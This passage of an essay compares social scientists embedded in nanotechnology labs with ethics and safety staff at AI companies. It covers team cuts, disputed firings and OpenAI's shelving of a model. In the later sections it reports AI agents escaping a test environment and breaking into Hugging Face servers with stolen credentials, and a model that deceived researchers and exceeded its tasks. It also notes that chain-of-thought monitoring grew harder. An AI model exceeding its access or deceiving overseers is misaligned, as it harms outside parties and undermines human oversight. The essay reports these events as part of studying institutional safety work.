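Scholars also have good reasons to keep quiet. Balmer and Bulpin, two British researchers who reviewed *Designing Human Practices* for *Tecnoscienza*, report that some synthetic biologists called the book an undignified airing of dirty laundry. They add that scientists had begun using Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about social scientists, which made it harder for others to set up collaborations. An embedded researcher who describes a failure frankly may therefore harm colleagues as well as herself. Rabinow had a professorship at Berkeley and could talk to the *New York Times* within months of resigning, but Viseu waited about eight years until it felt "safe", both for her career and for her former colleagues.

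### Doubleday at Cambridge

Robert Doubleday's post at Cambridge University began more promisingly. Mark Welland, who directed the nanotechnology collaboration there, had served on the expert group behind a Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report on the field. The report recommended public debate while the technology was still young, and Welland decided to act on that recommendation. Doubleday therefore had a host who wanted someone like him, while Viseu suspected that she did not. He had also trained as a chemist before moving to the social sciences.

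Turney visited Doubleday for *Times Higher Education* when Doubleday was six months into the job, and found the sociologist sitting in a corner of an open-plan office among about 100 researchers. Doubleday was supposed to help train doctoral students, translate public concerns into terms scientists could relate to, organise a wider public discussion and follow developments elsewhere in Europe. He worried that social scientists might become a "handmaiden" of innovation and ease public acceptance of whatever came next.

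The best sign of influence comes from work on a medical sensor for parts of the body that existing devices could not reach. When somebody pointed out that the readings might need to be kept private, the scientists began to think about building encryption into the basic design. On the scale of change, this is deliberation about a design choice, and it could have protected patients if the scientists followed through. But Turney does not say who raised the issue or whether the sensor ever had encryption. The suggestion was also easy to welcome, because it would improve the product without requiring the scientists to consider whether anyone should make it.

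Doubleday had been there for only six months when he gave his fairly cheerful interview, and Viseu might have given a similar one after six months at Cornell. She later wrote an article with him, which she lists among the "mostly ambivalent" reports by in-house social scientists. His career did not suffer. A University of Nottingham biography says he led a three-year project on the policy and public dimensions of nanotechnologies, funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Since 2012 he has run Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The Wellcome grant gave him income for this work from outside the laboratories, though Turney does not say who paid for the original post.

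### Proposed remedies

In her *Nature* column *Integration of social science into research is crucial* (2015), Viseu set out her main proposals for changing how institutions embed social scientists, including teams with operational and financial autonomy. Rabinow and Bennett recommend that scholars "remain adjacent" to the work they study, staying close to it without becoming part of it.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What happened where someone tried it |
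|---|---|---|
| A team instead of one person | Viseu had no ally when she proposed consulting users | SynBERC had a team, and the collaboration still broke down |
| Funding that the host does not control | The person who raises a concern depends on those who may dislike it | Arizona State's centre had its own grant and could criticise freely, but it could not direct research |
| Power to set the questions | Cornell insisted on a database that Viseu thought pointless | Rabinow's group wrote its own programme, but the centre and the NSF judged it by other expectations |
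| Review by peers | Cornell's reports to the NSF gave prominence to whatever was easy to count | Not tried at Cornell or SynBERC |
| A position beside the host | Insiders learn to watch what they say | The genome programme's scholars were free to criticise but had little influence |

SynBERC is a difficult case for Viseu's list. Rabinow had a like-minded colleague and several doctoral students, and together they decided what Human Practices should be. These were advantages over Viseu's position, but they did not protect the programme once its funder lost confidence in it. Independent funding would have helped more, because the researchers could at least have continued their work after the centre replaced their leader.

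Peer review would have changed whom the embedded researchers had to satisfy. Other social scientists would probably have given Viseu credit for her ethnography and little for the database. They might not have been lenient, though. Balmer and Bulpin admired the Human Practices work, but they found the book hard to read and agreed with critics that it ignored much of the existing scholarship. A host might also complain that peers reward publications whether or not anyone in the laboratory can use them.

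Viseu would ideally give social scientists separate funding with no requirement to join a large scientific project. She thinks this is unlikely, so she suggests grant-giving bodies modelled on the genome programme but with more autonomy. That would again distance social scientists from the laboratory, when embedding had tried to bring them closer. It also would not have obliged anyone at Cornell to consult the users, because none of these remedies gives social scientists a say in the host's decisions.

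In an afterword to a later reprint of her article, Viseu contrasts two pieces of advice on how embedded scholars should behave inside the laboratory. Rabinow and Bennett tell them to "speak the truth frankly". Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend "equivocal speech", which means leaving some things unsaid when saying them would only cause awkwardness. Viseu prefers "collaborative dissent", in which people work together while acknowledging that they have different goals, and do not treat disagreement as failure. She thinks this might reduce differences in power, though not remove them. At Cornell, where she was alone and on the director's payroll, she would have had little reason to risk dissenting.

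## What else changed nanotechnology research

Research funders, regulators and scientists worried about toxicity also influenced nanotechnology in these years, mostly without placing social scientists in laboratories. Their influence provides a comparison for judging how much embedding achieved. For example, a new waste procedure brought about by embedding is a smaller achievement if a funder could redirect a dozen laboratories with one announcement than if nobody else could change anything.

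### Safety becomes a chemistry problem

In 2001 the NSF funded the Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology at Rice University, mainly to find uses for nanotechnology, such as membranes that filter polluted water. Its director, the materials chemist Vicki Colvin, also wanted to know whether the new materials were safe. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, she said in 2002 that her team was "stunned" to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials.

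When Colvin and her colleague Mark Wiesner began to call publicly for such studies, other nanotechnologists, university leaders and funders tried to silence them. The critics, who included Colvin's own programme manager at the NSF, feared that the field would lose its funding if talk of risks turned the public against it. Some also said that toxicology was a job for regulators. Colvin answered that if nanomaterials were as new as their promoters claimed, they needed new safety data.

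The anthropologist Christopher Kelty observed the centre from 2003 to 2008 and wrote about it, partly with Elise McCarthy. Colvin told him that she had changed her own research in about 2004 because "if I'm out here talking about it, I need to be doing it".

For one of the first experiments, Colvin's student Christie Sayes took about five litres of water containing buckyballs, football-shaped molecules of 60 carbon atoms, to the Dallas laboratory of the toxicologist Eva Oberdörster. They exposed largemouth bass to the buckyballs for 48 or 96 hours and found signs of damage to the gills and brain. Oberdörster told Kelty that Colvin then refused to send more buckyballs because she did not like the direction of the results. Colvin took her name off the paper, but she gave Kelty different reasons. She thought the study had too few data and tested an uncoated form that companies seldom sold. Researchers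 from both groups later found that some of the toxic solvent used to prepare the buckyballs had stayed trapped in the clusters, which may have confounded the result.

Colvin's own first study, published in August 2004, compared the toxicity of different kinds of buckyball in tests on cells. Toxicity depended on the surface, so chemists could adjust it as they do other properties, such as colour or conductivity. Attaching water-soluble chemical groups made buckyballs much less toxic, while a more toxic version might be useful for killing cancer cells or bacteria.

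In *Making Nanomaterials Safer by Design*, Schwarz-Plaschg (2017) traces the term "safety by design" to Colvin in about 2004 or 2005. The term means studying a material's harmful effects and using the results to engineer a safer one. By Colvin's account, the idea won over Richard Smalley, Rice's Nobel laureate in chemistry, who had hated her earlier safety work. Toxicologists liked it less, because people who set out to make a safe material have a motive to find that it is safe. Colvin replied that toxicologists have a motive to find harm, because finding it keeps their funding secure.

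As far as anyone recorded, social scientists had little to do with this change. The centre's first budget included some money for social science, part of which paid for Kelty's research, so like Viseu he was an embedded researcher paid by his host. He does not claim to have influenced the experiments. In his account, the pressure came from a public argument in which environmental groups, companies, toxicologists and some social scientists took Colvin's side. The argument began over missing data, before there were any toxicity findings. Colvin's ambition also mattered, because a chemist could build a career on safety by design.

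Some of the influence ran from nanotechnology to social science. The Rice centre's requests for more social research contributed to the NSF's decision to fund the Arizona State and Santa Barbara centres in 2005. Bennett and Sarewitz found a similar pattern in the wider field, where scholars of science and society took up nanotechnology only after federal money became available in about 2001 and had no significant part in designing the research programmes on its social implications.

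Safety by design did not become normal practice everywhere. Krouwel, Dierickx and colleagues interviewed 29 researchers in nanotechnology, biotechnology and chemical engineering for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* (2022). The interviewees took safety very seriously, but they meant workplace safety. A chemist can work safely in that sense without considering what happens to a material after it is sold.

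### A funder consults the public

In June 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, invited proposals for about £15 million of research on nanotechnology for healthcare. The call was part of a £50 million programme across the UK's research councils (Corbyn, 2008, *Special deliveries get smaller*). The EPSRC could afford to concentrate on only one or two topics and had consulted the public before choosing them.

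Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council, describes the process on his blog, Soft Machines, in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. Academics, doctors and companies first helped identify six possible topics. That spring, a research firm held two workshops each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, with 88 members of the public, 22 in each city. Scientists and social scientists also took part. Council staff attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

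| Topic | What the public thought | In the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | First choice, because early information would help people change how they live | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Second choice, because it promised fewer side effects | Yes |
| Control of pathogens, for example with antimicrobial surfaces | Lower priority | No |
| Materials for regenerative medicine | Lower priority | No |
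| Discovery of new drugs | Lukewarm, because drug companies seemed likely to benefit | No |
| "Theranostics", devices that diagnose and treat a patient automatically | The strongest misgivings, because patients would lose control | No |

An advisory team of about a dozen experts, not the public, recommended the topics to the EPSRC, after also hearing from researchers, doctors and industry. Two topics chosen at random from the six would match the public's top two only one time in 15, but the experts did not choose at random, and doctors may have favoured early diagnosis for their own reasons.

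The exclusion of theranostics is better evidence that the dialogue mattered. Jones told Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, that scientists had been "really excited" by the idea and that the public's resistance gave the council something to think about that "was not obvious". Jones was on the dialogue's steering committee, so he had some interest in its success. But he described a specific disagreement between scientists and the public, and the council's decision matched the public's view.

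Corbyn's headline overstated the change. Liam Blackwell, the EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to the magazine that the council would still accept proposals in every area of study. A scientist who wanted to work on theranostics could apply for an ordinary grant. The council also promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns, hoping to influence the projects. Jack Stilgoe of the think-tank Demos told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the projects looked. Wilkins (2011) counts ten EPSRC nanomedicine grants worth £16.2 million in 2008, but the number of grants does not show how different the projects were.

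The Arizona State centre held a citizens' forum of about the same size that spring, but no funder was waiting for its results. In *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), Jones says the British dialogue was useful because its questions were concrete and it was explicitly linked to a policy decision.

The research councils soon made a much larger change, and Jones mentions no such exercise behind it. He writes in *Why has the UK given up on nanotechnology?* that their plans for 2011 to 2015 dropped the cross-council nanotechnology programme and organised shared programmes around themes such as ageing and environmental change. Established projects continued, but there was no longer a national programme to steer.

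### Money and rules for safety research

Between 2000 and 2004, the US national programme spent only about 0.5 percent of its budget on the implications of engineered nanoparticles, and most of that went to the Rice centre. In late 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put all of its nanotechnology research money, about $16.5 million, into studying implications. Colvin recalled that about $5 million a year then began to reach researchers outside her centre. Much of their work would probably not have happened without the money, so the funding had an unusually direct effect on research. Colvin told Kelty that she had written the EPA's call for proposals herself. If so, she helped the EPA decide what to fund while the NSF was discouraging her.

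Evidence of toxicity could also prevent research from being funded. In 2007 Colvin said that proposals to use quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, for imaging inside the body could not get funding from the National Institutes of Health because the dots were toxic. Many of these crystals contain cadmium, a poisonous metal. She said that the scientists who made them had accepted the problem and were working on alternatives and better coatings, while those who worked on carbon nanotubes were more defensive. If she was right, a funder declined work on safety grounds and a research community changed direction in response. This account rests on the remarks of one scientist, who was not describing her own proposals.

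Formal regulation seems to have had less effect. Colvin and her supporters realised that US regulators planned to apply the same tests to nanomaterials as to larger pieces of the same substances. In 2005 researchers from Rice and Georgia Tech showed that clusters of buckyballs in water behave neither like single molecules nor like a bulk solid. They suggested that the guidelines for handling buckyballs, which were based on the properties of ordinary carbon black, might need revision. In a later survey of 254 US specialists, scientists thought the agencies were unprepared for nanomaterials, and regulators thought so even more strongly.

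Funding for safety research sometimes produced little. British government bodies spent around £10 million on it from 2005 to 2008, but *Nanotechnologies* (2010), a review of the UK's position, calls progress "patchy" and finds gaps, duplication and results that could not be compared. One reason was that some topics did not seem academically challenging. Colvin had dealt with that problem by making safety an interesting question for chemists.

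Funders can also change what researchers have to write down. In 2009 the EPSRC required applicants for grants on nanotechnology and carbon capture to identify the wider impacts of their research, assess the risks and say who would be responsible for them. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study for the UK's national research assessment, calls this the first time the council had formally asked applicants to reflect on such things. The idea came from Richard Owen, an outside academic the council had asked to help plan the call. Applicants completed the forms cautiously and mostly listed risks to the researchers' own health, the same narrow view of safety that Krouwel and colleagues found.

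The council adopted a general policy on responsible innovation in 2013. In *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2021) report that the idea had taken hold within the council by then, but that university researchers have since adopted it only to a limited extent. Owen helped to develop the policy, so he had no obvious reason to play down its success. Researchers can more easily accept or ignore the council's current *Framework for responsible innovation* because it leaves them to decide how to put it into practice.

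### Who could change the direction of research

Moving social scientists closer to funders would not be enough if the funders did not want to hear from them. For *Higher-level responsiveness?* (2015), Fisher and Maricle interviewed decision-makers and staff who set nanotechnology research priorities in the United States and Britain. They asked how far these people had explicitly considered social questions when choosing what to fund. They found "limited integration" of such questions or of people who might raise them, and blamed long-standing institutional habits. The finding is more believable because officials who know that government policy expects them to think about society have a reason to exaggerate how much they do so. The healthcare dialogue was an exception, and Jones told Corbyn that he knew of no other public consultation that had tangibly determined funding.

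| Influence | Who decided | Highest level of change | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded social scientists | The laboratory's own researchers | Mostly procedure, with a few changes of direction inside projects | Good in a few cases, but no comparison with laboratories that had no visitor |
| The safety debate at Rice | Colvin, who ran both the laboratory and the centre | Research direction | Good for public pressure and her own ambition |
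| The EPA's money, 2003 | The agency, with Colvin's help | Research direction in several laboratories | Strong for the money, but her part in it rests on her own account |
| The toxicity of quantum dots | The National Institutes of Health | Declining proposals | Weak |
| The healthcare dialogue, 2008 | The EPSRC, on expert advice | Research direction in one funding call | Moderate |
| Statements of risk, 2009 | The EPSRC | Procedure | Strong for the forms, weak for any effect on research |
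| The end of the UK programme | The research councils | Stopping a programme | Clear who decided, but no sign that safety was the reason |

Most of the large changes of direction came from people who controlled funding, partly because a funding call can affect many laboratories while an embedded social scientist works in one. A doctoral student with twelve weeks and no budget was unlikely to have as much influence as a £15 million programme. Funders' decisions may also be overrepresented in the record because funders announce them, whereas a chemist may drop an experiment without recording why.

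The main counterexample is Rice, where Colvin changed the direction of her research from within the laboratory, against the wishes of officials at her main funder. But she was a centre director who could reassign her students, apply for other grants and advise a federal agency. The embedded social scientists could not do these things for their hosts, and most of the graduate students they interviewed could not do them either.

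Funders were also much better at choosing topics than at changing how researchers think. The EPSRC could leave theranostics out of a funding call, but its risk forms did little to make applicants think about people outside the laboratory. Miorin's conversation about municipal waste suggests that an embedded researcher might have done more by questioning the same applicants in person, although nobody compared the two methods.

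## Ethics, societal-impact and safety staff employed by AI companies

An AI company pays for its own research, chooses which models to train and decides when to release them. In nanotechnology those powers mostly belonged to different organisations, so a social scientist could persuade a whole laboratory without influencing the funder that set its direction. Staff who study ethical, social or safety questions at an AI company work for the same company as the people who can cancel a project. They also depend on that company for their salaries, as Viseu depended on Cornell.

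### What the staff do

Job titles vary and the work overlaps, but ethics, societal-impact and safety staff have different powers.

Ethics staff, often called responsible AI teams, work mostly on products. They might check whether a system makes more errors for one group of people than for another, and advise the engineers who are preparing it for launch. The product manager usually decides whether there is time to act on the advice.

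Societal-impact staff study what happens when people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that studies how AI affects people "both individually and collectively". Such a team's findings can inform executives and the public, but the company doesn't have to retrain a model because of them.

Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and for misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend). They also develop ways to monitor and control models. They often examine a model before its release, so their results can be a reason not to release it. At OpenAI, they can also appeal to several oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, which gained the authority in 2024 to delay a release over safety concerns.

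| Decision | Ethics staff | Societal-impact staff | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topics | Mostly respond to products that others have planned | Study how people use AI and what follows | Study tests and control methods, within the computing power they receive |
| Training | Advise, often after training is over | Supply findings that others may use | Test models and propose changes |
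| Release | Advise, though a few companies require a formal review | No known formal power | Supply test results that can hold up a release |
| Publication | Seldom their main concern | Their main source of influence, within company limits | Often publish, within company limits |

### Teams that companies cut or broke up

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020, after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. In February 2021 Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

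Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide policy. The team it cut had helped designers apply such policy to particular products, which was closer to what a STIR visitor did in a laboratory.

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) recounts Leike's complaint that the company had denied the team the resources it needed and become increasingly hostile to safety work. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*,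 Altman and Brockman (2024) replied that the company would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". Sam Altman, the chief executive, also agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do".

OpenAI's public promise of a fifth of its computing power was a much larger commitment than any nanotechnology centre made to its social scientists. If Leike was right, OpenAI broke that promise, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

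OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about its security.

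Other staff complained about limits on publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. Miles Brundage, who led a team that considered how OpenAI and society should prepare for AI that matches human abilities, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He said that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously if he worked for a nonprofit, because they tend to dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

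These episodes show what companies did to their teams, but not what the teams had achieved. A company would be unlikely to target a team that never affected anything, but companies also cut teams to save money or because priorities change.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the best-known interview study, gives a fuller picture of ethics staff's ordinary work. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore lean towards people with a grievance or people with nothing very sensitive to reveal.

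The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly. Their difficulties came from how the companies worked:

- Launch dates took priority. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch.
- Companies rewarded numerical results. An intern called James had to find evidence that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its platform down. He never saw evidence that strong.
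- Managers kept reorganising teams. James had three bosses in three months, and other staff lost the contacts they relied on to persuade people.
- Objecting was risky. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the person who would have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did.

Interviewees thought that women and people from minorities ran the greatest risk, and many mentioned Gebru.

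Kate, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. Fisher had similarly recommended midstream modulation in Colorado as an aid to goals engineers already had. The approach works only when the ethical choice also improves the product. Several interviewees described cases in which the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is hard to present to a product team as an improvement.

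Ali and colleagues did find that staff who reviewed a product early in its design sometimes changed its direction. A few staff described companies that required an impact assessment at the start and sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. On the scale of change, these assessments are a change in procedure. But when the researchers asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team, six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

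Later research suggests that the work has become more routine but not much more powerful. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, testing for unfair outcomes usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Since about 2023, more companies have had specialist posts and regular procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

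Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are understaffed, and specialists in design and policy often have little job security. Some companies now include documentation in staff performance indicators, much as Flipse and colleagues had proposed for DSM. This gives staff a reason to document their work, but practitioners in several studies feared that responsible AI work was turning into box-ticking.

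Ethics staff often get more resources by citing regulation, including laws that have not yet taken effect. Formal authority also had more effect than persuasion in nanotechnology.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so a company will sometimes let its researchers publish unflattering findings, at least about the industry as a whole. The evidence they reviewed was mostly testimony. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature covers how staff feel about their influence much better than which decisions they changed.

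The study by Ali and colleagues also provides little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. The smallest employer in its sample had about 6,000 people, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic employed in 2022.

### Anthropic's societal impacts team

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Hayden Field's 2025 profile in The Verge, describes a nine-person team at Anthropic that has no direct counterpart at the company's main competitors. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, came from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He sees his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and sharing them with Anthropic's leaders and the public.

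eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reports that Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026. The institute also includes the company's economists and its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark runs it as Head of Public Benefit. A founder can get a finding in front of the other executives much more easily than Viseu could at Cornell. Clark also has a large personal interest in the company, which could make him more cautious about publishing findings that would damage it.

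Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company is learning and to work with people outside it. This is mainly a promise about communication, and it does not give the societal impacts team a say in whether Anthropic trains or releases a model.

The clearest practical effect on record is modest. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that researchers from the team helped build, which finds patterns in large numbers of Claude conversations without requiring staff to read them. The company used it to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam. The usual checks on individual conversations would have missed the network because no single conversation had broken the rules. This change in procedure probably improved the service, but the finding was not very inconvenient for Anthropic, which had every reason to want the spam gone.

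There is no comparable public example of the team changing how Anthropic trained a model or persuading the company to hold one back. The team may have done so privately. A researcher who persuades a colleague to change a training dataset has no particular reason to announce it, and the company might not allow the announcement.

### OpenAI's economic research

Control over publication matters most for staff whose influence depends on publishing. In late 2025 *WIRED* reported that at least two researchers had left OpenAI because they thought it was too guarded about research that showed AI in a bad light. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was moving away from real research and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI" (quoted from *WIRED* by Windows Central).

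Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected this in an internal memo. He argued that to act as a responsible leader in AI, the company had to build solutions as well as point out problems. His argument has some merit, because a company whose products may put people out of work ought to do more than measure the job losses. But it can also justify holding back an unwelcome finding until there is a solution to announce with it, which may take years.

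Outsiders can't easily check Cunningham's claim, because if managers discourage an economist from starting a study, there is no rejected paper to find. He saw the work and gave up his job over it, but he was describing a general drift, which honest people could judge differently.

The dispute is about whether the economists could still report what they found. If they could not, they would have little hope of changing anything else. The dispute does not show a change at any level of the scale.

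### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed

In early 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies. No public evidence shows that her objection led to her dismissal, though the timing invites suspicion.

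A larger dispute began on 1 October. OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had allegedly passed confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited the *Journal* for this account.

The background was a security incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) explains that a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's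 technical contact inside OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no specifics. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

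Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side on 8 October in a letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood, during an investigation without precedent for which the company was still writing the rules.
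- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. Board members and senior executives knew about this, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

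All three denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

The two accounts disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was developing them as it went along. Both could be partly right, since a firm can have a clear general policy on confidential information and still have no settled practice for an investigator who needs to see almost everything. In a carefully worded denial, the researchers write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, which is different from saying they never shared anything confidential.

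Wang's explanation concerns an executive's inbox and doesn't involve METR, so it supports neither the claim that all three passed secrets to an evaluator nor the claim that OpenAI was punishing people for working with one. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by saying which rules each person broke, although employers often avoid discussing such details publicly.

Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious. The three former employees wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but an employee who sees a company dismiss METR's main technical contact without a public explanation might reasonably share less with evaluators. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document shared with outside researchers.

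The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR and three other evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The researchers also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outsiders. Such rules would change procedure and would be useful to whoever has Korbak's job now.

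### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

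OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

This is at the top of the scale of change, a level no embedded social scientist in the nanotechnology cases is known to have reached. It was closer to a delay than a permanent stop, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A delay of about a month is still significant for a company that had launched three models in September alone.

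| Case | Highest level of change with public evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviews early in product design | Direction of a product | Interviewees' own accounts, at companies they did not name |
| Required impact assessments | Procedure | A few interviewees |
| Google, Microsoft and OpenAI teams, 2020 to 2024 | None shown | Good evidence of what happened to the teams, little of what they had changed |
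| Anthropic's societal impacts team | Procedure | Anthropic's own account of finding spam |
| OpenAI's economic research | None shown | A departing researcher's complaint, which the company rejects |
| Balesni's work on monitoring commitments | Deliberation among executives and board members | The dismissed researchers' letter |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Delaying or declining a release | Strong for the decision and the stated reason, weaker for who was responsible |

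The table probably understates the staff's routine influence. Companies announce new institutes and journalists report dismissals, but hardly anyone writes about a safety researcher who gets a test added or a risky feature removed. Non-disclosure agreements hide much of the rest. The record could also make the companies look better than they are, because they are more likely to publicise a model they held back than a warning they overruled.

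### Why the safety tests could stop a release

OpenAI's explanation depends on a standard. If the company had set one before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, the safety staff could report that the model had failed without having to persuade anyone that deception was bad or invent a limit on the spot. Ethics staff in the interviews by Ali and colleagues seldom had such a standard. When they recommended fairness tests, engineers asked whether the passing mark was 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no answer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI later said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It is less clear how precisely the standard defined failure, or how much it left executives to decide.

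OpenAI's researchers also had unusually direct evidence, because they could show colleagues the model lying to them, whereas James had been trying to predict what a platform would do to society. This kind of misbehaviour is also bad for business, since few customers want software that ignores instructions and opens applications without permission. As with the new catalyst in Colorado, practical and safety reasons favoured the same choice. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but harmed other people would be a better test of how much the safety staff could achieve.

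Test results don't always stop a release. One way to monitor a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it intends to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues write that this had become harder with Astra-class models, and that Korbak had worked on finding out why. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. The letter does not mention any proposal to hold the model back, so executives may not have overruled a warning. But the release does suggest that a known safety problem may have little effect unless the company has decided in advance how serious a problem must be to affect a release.

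Someone with authority also had to accept the delay. Morgan, a former ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues, said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. At OpenAI, the safety chief explained the decision publicly and the company backed her. It is not publicly known who made the final decision, but the safety staff could not have carried it out if senior management had opposed it.

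Outside pressure probably made that support easier to get. The Hugging Face break-in had shown what could happen when OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra had the same problem. METR's report had come out only a month earlier, and on 12 September Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company. There was also pressure from employees, 394 of whom had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Another accident caused by a model that had failed its safety tests would have been very hard to defend, though none of this proves that OpenAI would have released the model in a quieter year.

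The standard and the test results seem to have been necessary, because without them there would have been nothing definite to act on. Executive support was necessary too. The role of outside pressure is harder to judge, partly because it may have helped produce both the stricter standard and the executives' willingness to apply it.

The delay also did less commercial damage than it might have. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before, so it had new products to sell while its researchers worked on the next version. The choice would have been much harder if GPT-6.1 Astra had been its only answer to a competitor's better model.

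## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

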